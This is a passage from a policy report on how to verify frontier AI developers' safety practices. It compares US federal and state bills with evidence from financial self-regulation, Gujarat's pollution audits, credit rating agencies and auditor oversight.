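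The next Congress may prefer the November version. Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling and is drafting a separate bill on AI testing and audits. Some Republicans also oppose preemption, which Chip Roy of Texas called a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). But a federal floor gives companies less of the uniformity that attracted them to a national law, so the bill could lose industry support.

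### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The three laws are otherwise so similar that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls them a common regulatory model.

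The audit applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

The auditor checks the company's compliance, so the Illinois scheme resembles the federal bill's yearly audit rather than its IVO assessment. Much of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own framework, which the developer must publish, follow and update every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires the framework to address the assessment of catastrophic risk, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The Act also has rules on the auditor's access, on reporting, and on keeping and publishing the results. Publication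 lets buyers, journalists and other states compare developers' records.

An Illinois audit can therefore detect broken promises more reliably than weak ones. The auditor's job is to find violations, not to raise the standard, so a developer could reduce its risk of failing by promising less. Publishing the frameworks limits this tactic because critics can see vague promises.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A fine of that size matters less to a company that earns billions than the published finding that led to it.

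Illinois and the federal bill would also require audits of somewhat different companies. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue, but only $800 million of AI spending over three years, would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would need one only under the federal bill. The federal test better covers companies that build powerful models before they have many customers.

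### States that leave the choice to companies

Three other states have taken up voluntary approaches. Connecticut chose a pilot, Virginia chose a study, and Ohio legislators have a bill, HB 628. Legislators can use a pilot to learn what verification costs and which companies volunteer before deciding whether to require it. But the volunteers are likely to be the companies with the least to hide, so good results would not show how verification works on the others. A study is cheaper, but it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and very little exists.

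### Review by government, and the aviation model

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, has proposed mandatory government review of AI models. Under this approach, developers cannot shop around for a lenient reviewer, and an official who answers to elected politicians decides how much risk is acceptable. Government can also use classified information about weapons that a private firm may not see. The difficulty is getting the necessary expertise. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale, which indicates what even supervising private verifiers might cost.

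Days before the June draft appeared, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Gottheimer's approach would make government review mandatory.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would make independent evaluation of AI models compulsory. It follows the example of aviation, where the government must certify the design of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under the plan in Dario Amodei's essay of that month, the government could stop the release of models that failed the evaluation.

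This closes the gap in the FRONTIER Act between inadequate precautions and imminent catastrophe, because a model could be stopped for failing a standard. But the standard must be precise enough to justify stopping a product, and aviation had decades of crashes and engineering research to draw on in developing one. A false alarm would also do more damage than under the House bill, where an IVO's criticism alone does not halt sales. Anthropic's support is more credible than a promise to volunteer because it is one of the companies that would have to comply. It might still gain if the cost of evaluation deterred smaller competitors.

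OpenAI has focused on making state laws uniform. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members have included Google, Meta and Amazon, wants one federal standard instead. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a conference on 1 December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable objection to AI laws in general but a weak one to compulsory verification, which Illinois and the federal bill both limit to companies with very large revenues or budgets. At the same event, Alan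 Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. This would give companies most of the uniformity they want, but at a higher standard than many would choose.

### Which schemes are closest to the MRO?

Of the schemes compared below, the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessment is the closest to the original MRO. The government would license competing private bodies, each would propose its own methods, and a body could lose its licence for poor results. Participation is compulsory and the legislature defines the outcome, and in both respects the bill is closer to Hadfield and Clark's theory than SB 813 ever was. Unlike the MRO model, it assesses a developer's precautions but doesn't certify its products, and it gives the developer no protection in court.

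The Illinois audit is much further from the multistakeholder regulatory organisation model, because it uses private auditors to enforce promises that developers write themselves. The enacted SB 813 keeps official recognition of verifiers and lets them propose methods, but it has neither the certificate nor a required outcome.

| Scheme | Compulsory or voluntary? | Who sets the standard? | Who chooses and pays the verifier? | What follows a failure? | Legal effect in court |
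|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as introduced, 2025 | Voluntary | Each MRO, under a plan the state approves | The company | Loss of the certificate | Certified products get an affirmative defence |
| SB 813 as enacted, 2026 | Voluntary | IVOs propose methods; the state identifies existing standards | The company | No penalty for missing a standard | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
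| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compulsory for large frontier developers | The developer's framework, within federal minimum requirements | The developer | Published findings; fines for breaking the framework | No protection for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Compulsory for very large frontier developers | Congress sets the outcome; IVOs propose methods for federal approval | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if the risk is imminent | No protection for the developer; near-total immunity for the IVO |
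| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory above $500 million in yearly revenue | The Act, and the developer's own framework | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act |

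## How have self-regulatory organisations in finance performed?

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) called cooperation between business and government "a proven approach" to achieving goals that would otherwise require regulation. American stockbroking provides a long record for checking this claim, because a private body has policed securities dealers since 1939.

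### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

In 1934, Congress let stock exchanges do much of their own policing. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the arrangement to the *over-the-counter* market, in which dealers trade shares directly with one another. Dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year, according to a 1996 SEC report. In 2007, the NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

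NASD membership was voluntary at first, as certification under SB 813 would have been. But members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities for the public.

Such a firm must now join FINRA, and its brokers must register and pass exams. FINRA's staff inspect the firm's records, investigate complaints and can demand documents and testimony. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and can bar brokers from working for any member firm. The firm or broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

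### One rule and one disciplinary case

In 1995 the SEC proposed requiring dealers to show the public the better prices that many of them offered one another on private electronic systems. The NASD had to change its rules and trading systems to match. It filed its amendments on 18 November 1996, and the SEC published them for comment. The NASD revised the proposal on 9 January 1997, and the SEC approved part of it the next day. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) date the first stage of the change to 20 January, nine weeks after the filing.

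In this case the SEC had set the policy and the NASD supplied the details. FINRA often proposes changes itself, but it still has to file them with the SEC, whether they affect its rules or its fees.

A disciplinary case can take much longer. In 2006 John Saad, a regional director at a brokerage, claimed expenses for a business trip that had not taken place. The brokerage fired him, and FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2007. A hearing panel barred him from the industry. The National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry, upheld the bar, and so did the SEC.

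Saad then appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which sent the case back to the SEC twice. In 2013 the court faulted the SEC for overlooking circumstances in Saad's favour. In 2017 it asked the SEC to consider whether the bar protected investors or merely punished Saad. The SEC upheld the bar each time, and the court accepted that decision in 2020, 13 years after the complaint. Most cases end sooner because the firm or broker settles.

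### Size, money and caseload

FINRA had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives (brokers and other sales staff) in 2025. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), its own staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during the year, largely because of a voluntary buyout.

Taxpayers do not fund FINRA. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion and operating revenue of $1.62 billion. About $1.09 billion of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on each firm's income, trading volume and number of representatives. Another $420 million comes from charges for services such as registration and exams, and $114 million from contract work, mostly for stock exchanges.

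FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when it sets staff pay. This reduces the temptation to fine firms to raise money, although the board can still spend fines on technology or investor education.

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms, about three for every ten members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations with a specific cause. It barred 187 people and suspended 235, and it expelled one firm and suspended four. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, ordered firms and brokers to pay $17.1 million to harmed customers, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

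FINRA is bringing fewer formal cases. Its *Key Statistics* show 808 new disciplinary actions in 2020 and 730 in 2024. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found a fall from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) connects this to the Trump administration's reduced emphasis on regulation, but also reports that the decline has lasted a decade. However, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that total sanctions rose 77% in 2025 by the law firm's count, so the average sanction per case increased.

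These numbers do not show whether investors are safer. Fewer cases could mean that firms are behaving better or that FINRA is investigating less thoroughly. FINRA points out that it also resolves many problems informally, through a programme it expanded in 2025. Informal resolution may fix problems sooner, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

### The Nasdaq pricing affair

The NASD's worst known failure concerned Nasdaq, the stock market it founded in 1971 and then both owned and policed. A Nasdaq dealer quoted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price on the market is the *spread*, which is a cost to investors. Dealers at the time generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar.

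Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quoting in quarters kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would have lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading activity and other influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

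Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* Publicity would probably not have had this effect if dealers' costs had kept the spreads wide.

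The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and took testimony from traders. They found that dealers had followed a pricing convention in more than 80% of the American stocks on Nasdaq's main list. A dealer whose bid and ask prices were at least 75 cents apart was expected to quote only in even eighths of a dollar. Traders who broke the convention received harassing calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

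The strongest evidence came from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not appear on Nasdaq. The same dealers priced the same shares there in odd and even eighths almost equally often. They could evidently trade at finer price increments when this did not reduce what they earned from the public.

Some economists dispute that the dealers succeeded in raising costs. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek 1996) offers *preference trading* as an explanation. Brokers sent orders to favoured dealers, who matched the best price on the market even when another dealer had quoted it, so a dealer gained little by quoting a better price.

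*Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) studied 1,044 shares that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges and found no support for successful collusion. It also cites studies in which most other shares did not react to the publicity the way Microsoft's had. The NASD had once hired Benston to review the original research but did not pay for this paper, which an academic journal rejected.

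The dispute matters less for judging the NASD than for judging the dealers. Benston accepts that some traders apparently tried to fix prices, and the SEC found that the NASD had evidence of this for years without investigating it.

### What the NASD knew, and why it did nothing

In 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, a rival market, saying that spreads were wider there. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter in June 1990. One member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls about it. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association.

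In June 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo for NASD management describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. The executive recommended protecting those dealers from harassment, but the NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's finding became public in 1994, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit the study. Its agreement with one outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

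The SEC traced this inaction partly to the dealers' influence within the NASD. Firms that dealt in Nasdaq shares understood the convention best, but they also profited from it. They held a majority or a large share of the seats on the NASD's board and dominated its most important committees. The staff needed permission from a committee of members to start a disciplinary case, and the same committee then judged it.

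The NASD's enforcement also suited the dealers. It put substantial resources into cases against small firms that annoyed dealers by using an automatic order system. But from 1991 to 1994 it brought only six cases for failing to honour quoted prices against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 such cases in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concerns.

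In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD agreed to a series of changes or had already begun them:

- People from outside the industry became a majority on its board.
- It put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries.
- Member committees lost the power to decide whether a disciplinary case could start.
- Professional hearing officers would preside over cases, although industry representatives kept a majority on each panel.
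- It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff, and agreed to build a record that followed each order from receipt to execution.

The NASD later sold Nasdaq in stages between 2000 and 2006, which removed the conflict between owning a market and regulating it. According to Benston, dealers paid more than $900 million to settle a class action by investors.

The reforms show that a supervising agency can fix a private regulator. But they came six years after the Trading Committee's discussion, and only after two economists and several newspapers had exposed the problem. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

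### Brokers who offend again

A later study, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow all 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at any time from 2005 to 2015. It counted six of the database's 23 categories of disclosures about brokers as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory actions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award.

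About 7.3% of the brokers had at least one such disclosure, and 0.6% received a new one in a given year. The median settlement was $40,000. Brokers with a record were about five times as likely as the average broker to offend again. Among those still registered, 27% of brokers with a record had more than one disclosure, whereas chance alone would have produced about 2%. (The final version, which Egan and colleagues published in 2019, puts the share of repeat offenders at roughly one-third.)

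Employers punished misconduct more often than these figures suggest. Almost half of the brokers with a new disclosure had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other brokers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Misconduct was also more common at firms with retail customers and in counties with many elderly or less educated residents.

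This is a serious criticism of FINRA, because it holds these brokers' records and can bar them. Misconduct among brokers is concentrated in a small group, so a regulator could prevent much of it by watching relatively few people. Doctors, whom the study uses as a comparison, have a similar yearly rate of malpractice claims, about 1%, but the claims are spread across more than half of all doctors.

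The true rate of misconduct could be higher or lower than the study's 7.3%. A disclosure is not proof of guilt, since firms sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the expense of fighting them, and the study does not count unreported misconduct.

The study also cannot show whether a government agency would have done better. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates directly. But about 84% of those advisers were also registered with FINRA, which leaves few under the SEC alone for comparison.

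FINRA has since adopted rules aimed at this problem. Since 2021, a firm has had to consult FINRA before taking on someone with a recent criminal conviction or at least two other serious marks on their record. Under another rule, in force since 2022, FINRA compares each firm's misconduct record with those of firms of similar size and can require the worst firms to set money aside in a restricted account or limit their business. The study's data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether either rule has worked.

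### The case for self-regulation

The SEC set out the advantages of self-regulation even while criticising the NASD. It said that people in the industry understand complicated markets and should be able to respond quickly to problems, and that their organisation can demand more ethical conduct than the law does. FINRA still relies on industry knowledge, and member firms sit on its board and committees and help to judge some disciplinary cases. The Nasdaq affair weakens the SEC's argument but does not refute it. The Trading Committee had the expertise it needed in 1990, but its members had an incentive not to use it.

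Defenders also point out that the industry bears the cost. Customers probably pay part of it through higher charges, but taxpayers do not. A government agency could charge fees too, and FINRA has long collected fees on share sales, at rates set by the SEC, that go to the US Treasury. But Congress decides how much the SEC may spend, while FINRA's board sets FINRA's budget.

This freedom lets FINRA do work that the SEC could not do without far more staff and money. On an average day in 2025, its systems processed about 885 billion market events, such as orders and trades, to look for manipulation and other misconduct. Its income rises with trading, so it can grow with the market. In 2025 it could afford $150 million in rebates to members while reducing its staff, which suggests that its board, rather than a shortage of money, limits how much it does.

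### Which of FINRA's powers would an MRO have had?

Like FINRA, an MRO under the March 2025 text of SB 813 would not have depended on the state budget. It would have differed from FINRA in most other respects.

| | FINRA | MRO, March 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | No members; developers could choose to become clients |
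| Monopoly or competition? | In practice, the only body of its kind for brokers | One or more MROs, each with its own standards |
| Power to fine | Yes; it can also suspend, bar and expel | None in the bill; it could prescribe remedies and withdraw a certificate |
| Approval of rules | The SEC reviews proposed changes, usually after public comment | The Attorney General judges the plan as a whole and may not modify it |
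| Board | Representatives of member firms and the public | No required composition; the MRO audits its own board every year |
| Funding | Fees from members, users and other regulators | Not specified; the MRO audits its own funding every year |
| Appeal | A council within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | None specified |

FINRA's discipline depends mainly on compulsory membership. A firm it expels can no longer do most of its business, and a broker it bars cannot move to another member firm. Under SB 813, by contrast, a developer that lost its MRO certificate would have lost its legal defence but could have kept selling the product. It could also have applied to another MRO, because the bill did not require MROs to tell one another about developers they had rejected.

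FINRA's near-monopoly prevents firms from shopping for a lenient regulator, but it also leaves no rival to take over when FINRA fails. In Hadfield's theory, competing regulators have a reason to expose one another's mistakes. The letter from the New York Stock Exchange gives this idea some support, since a competitor drew attention to Nasdaq's wide spreads. But the NASD treated the letter as a commercial threat, and only the SEC's investigation forced reform.

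Before 1975, the SEC could do little against an SRO except end its registration or use its own rulemaking power, and it rarely acted. Congress then gave it lesser penalties, which allowed it to censure the NASD in 1996 and order specific reforms while brokers stayed under regulation. SB 813 would have put California's Attorney General in much the same position as the SEC before 1975, with no power to fine, censure or order reforms for failures that did not justify revocation.

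An MRO would also have had less power than FINRA to get information from a company that did not need its certificate. FINRA can punish a member that refuses to hand over records, whereas an MRO could only have refused or withdrawn the certificate. Outsiders would have had less information too. Christie and Schultz could detect the Nasdaq convention because dealers' prices were public, but the bill required MROs to report assessment results only in aggregate.

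SB 813 would have had the Attorney General assess each applicant's independence from the AI industry, to try to avoid the NASD's main weakness. A body run by dealers, like the NASD of 1990, should have failed that test. An MRO funded by its clients' fees would still have had a reason to please them, as auditors and credit rating agencies do.

The comparison with SROs therefore gives little support to the MRO as California first proposed it. FINRA achieved what it did as a compulsory body with almost no competitors, under a federal agency that reviews its rules and can order it to reform. Its predecessor had most of those advantages and still ignored a pricing scheme for years. A closer equivalent for AI would require developers to join and would let the supervising agency impose penalties milder than revocation. It would also give the private body more power over companies, and litigants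 have already challenged FINRA's powers as unconstitutional.

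## Do verifiers paid by the companies they check lower their standards?

Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, AI companies choose and pay their own verifiers. AI Frontiers considers this a key design flaw because it gives verifiers a financial reason to go easy on developers. That incentive is stronger the more clients a verifier would lose by being strict and the longer its leniency would go unnoticed.

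### What leniency is worth

Suppose a licensed verifier has ten clients that each pay $2 million a year, and its licence lasts three years. If the verifier is strict, two clients leave for a more lenient competitor. The other eight pay $48 million over one licence term and $96 million over two.

A lax verifier keeps all ten clients and earns $60 million in the first term. It earns the same again in the second term unless the government has taken away its licence. If the chance of that is *p*, its expected income over two terms, in millions of dollars, is:

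60 + 60 × (1 − *p*) = 120 − 60*p*

This is more than $96 million whenever *p* is below 40%, so the threat of losing the licence deters this verifier only if the government would catch and remove it at least 40% of the time.

A verifier that expects to stay in business longer has more to lose if its licence is revoked. Over four terms, a strict verifier earns $192 million. A lax verifier with a probability *p* of losing its licence after the first term can expect to earn 240 − 180*p* million dollars, so being lax is more profitable only if *p* is below about 27%.

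Delay has the opposite effect. If the harm from poor testing becomes known only at the end of the third term, the lax verifier has already collected $180 million, and only its fourth-term income is at risk. Its expected income is 240 − 60*p* million dollars, and laxity is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 80%. A verifier that plans only two terms ahead has no reason to worry about such harm.

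These figures leave out the cost of testing, which is higher for a strict verifier and makes leniency more attractive. They also leave out clients who would pay extra for a verifier that their customers trust. A strict verifier won't lose clients to competitors if they are all equally strict. The number of clients also matters, because a verifier with only three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

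### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. On paper, the board could strip auditors of certification for false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row.

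Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements would have cost about 40,000 rupees at the textile factories that made up most of the sample, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

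- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

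The colleges also took readings at a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

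The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. This suggests that choosing honest AI verifiers is not enough if their incentives are bad.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, but a smaller reduction remains when the researchers limit their influence. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the board punished plants. It usually closed them or cut off their electricity only for extreme violations, so honest reports changed the behavior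 of the plants that expected punishment. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a bad report from an IVO would not by itself stop a developer from selling a model.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, but there is weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. And auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

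Gujarat's board adopted random assignment in 2015, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the board's revised scheme cited it.

AI verification would be harder to reform in this way. A second team can measure the concentration of particles in smoke with the same equipment a few days later. There is no equivalent measurement of a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A second team could easily discover that a verifier had skipped a test, but two competent teams might disagree about whether the test was good enough. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the handful of bodies that Fathom thought could qualify as MROs.

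### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Governments also use ratings in their rules, for example to limit what pension funds may buy. Defaults are rare and may happen years after the rating, so a lenient agency can collect fees for a long time before its mistakes become obvious.

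Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities, bundled many of those securities again, and paid rating agencies to assess the results. The three largest agencies' revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its top rating, in 2006. The subcommittee concluded that inaccurate triple-A ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis", HousingWire reported.

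The crisis does not prove that fees caused the bad ratings. The agencies had little experience of house prices falling nationwide, and their models could have failed even if investors had paid for the ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite test the effect of fees more directly. One found that, within the same agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team handling new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. It found a wider gap between their ratings when the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

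Regulators and investors often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the paper could compare the ratings that its larger rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave under more and less competition.

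Where Fitch had a larger market share, its rivals' ratings were higher and matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one calculation, when competition was weak, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high ("investment-grade") rating, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

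Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had simply grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. They suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable by reducing the profits the older agencies expected in future. Similarly, in the licence example, a verifier that expects to earn less in its second term has less reason to fear losing its licence.

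In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's growth and reached a different conclusion. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Research on government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did so. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

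Competition between client-paid verifiers can therefore lower standards, but it does not always do so. The risk may be higher for frontier AI. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so a rating agency can usually offend one without losing much of its business. An AI verifier would have few potential clients, so offending one would put more of its business at risk. Investors can also eventually check ratings against defaults, and no one yet has as good a check on AI verifiers.

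### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury then convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. Its clients left, and it had almost completely shut down by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

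Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor that loses its reputation can go out of business. But that risk did not make Andersen careful enough, and its closure left four large firms to audit most big companies, so governments now have reason to avoid destroying another.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit body supervised by the SEC. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Act restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had supported this.

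PCAOB inspectors still often find that auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinions. This was true of 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms in 2024 was about 20%. These figures probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. A poor audit also does not mean that the company's accounts are wrong. But the figures suggest that even regular inspections and fines do not make client-paid auditors reliably thorough.

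The inspector can also lose political support. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision before the bill became law.

### A game with two ways to pay the regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical game to study Hadfield and Clark's proposed market. The players are 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying others that earn more rather than by calculating a perfect strategy. The government decides how to reward the regulators but is not a player.

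Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, investing costs the regulator 1 unit of profit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that doesn't invest catches no unsafe companies.

The companies see what their regulator has chosen, then race in pairs to bring a product to market. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of causing a disaster. If the regulator catches it, the company must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Each company follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its regulator has invested in good testing.

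If the government pays every regulator the same amount, none has a reason to invest in catching unsafe companies. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other schemes. A *bounty* pays the regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows how much a regulator gains or loses, based on these numbers and the model's formulas.

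| Companies' strategy | Bounty: regulator invests | Bounty: regulator does not invest | Vigilant: regulator invests | Vigilant: regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The reason for this result can be seen in the bottom row. Under the bounty, a good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would never collect it. Regulators learn to stop investing, and in the long run companies go back to behaving as unsafely as they would with no regulators.

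Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator keeps its payment when companies behave safely, while a poor one has to return it. Investing in good testing is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost. Some regulators still don't invest, because they earn more by doing nothing when companies are always safe. This neglect can eventually lead companies to become unsafe again. A much larger payment would make more regulators invest, but some would slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

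The model rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the government can discover unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. The second is that companies cannot switch from their assigned regulator to a more lenient one, which leaves out the main temptation in the licence example.

None of the American laws or bills would pay verifiers in either way. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the vigilant scheme, because an IVO would keep its licence and its income from developers unless an AI model it had verified turned out to fall short. As in the theoretical model, the threat of losing that income works only if someone finds the failures.

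### Freedman and Scholl on the market for verifiers

In 2026 Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, debated this problem in the online publication Transformer. Freedman argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about AI from political decisions.

Freedman's case for outside verification is strongest where the public would otherwise have to rely on what companies disclose. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in Fortune that people learned of that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them. No independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. This is a good reason to give outsiders access, but it does not show that developers should choose which outsiders get it.

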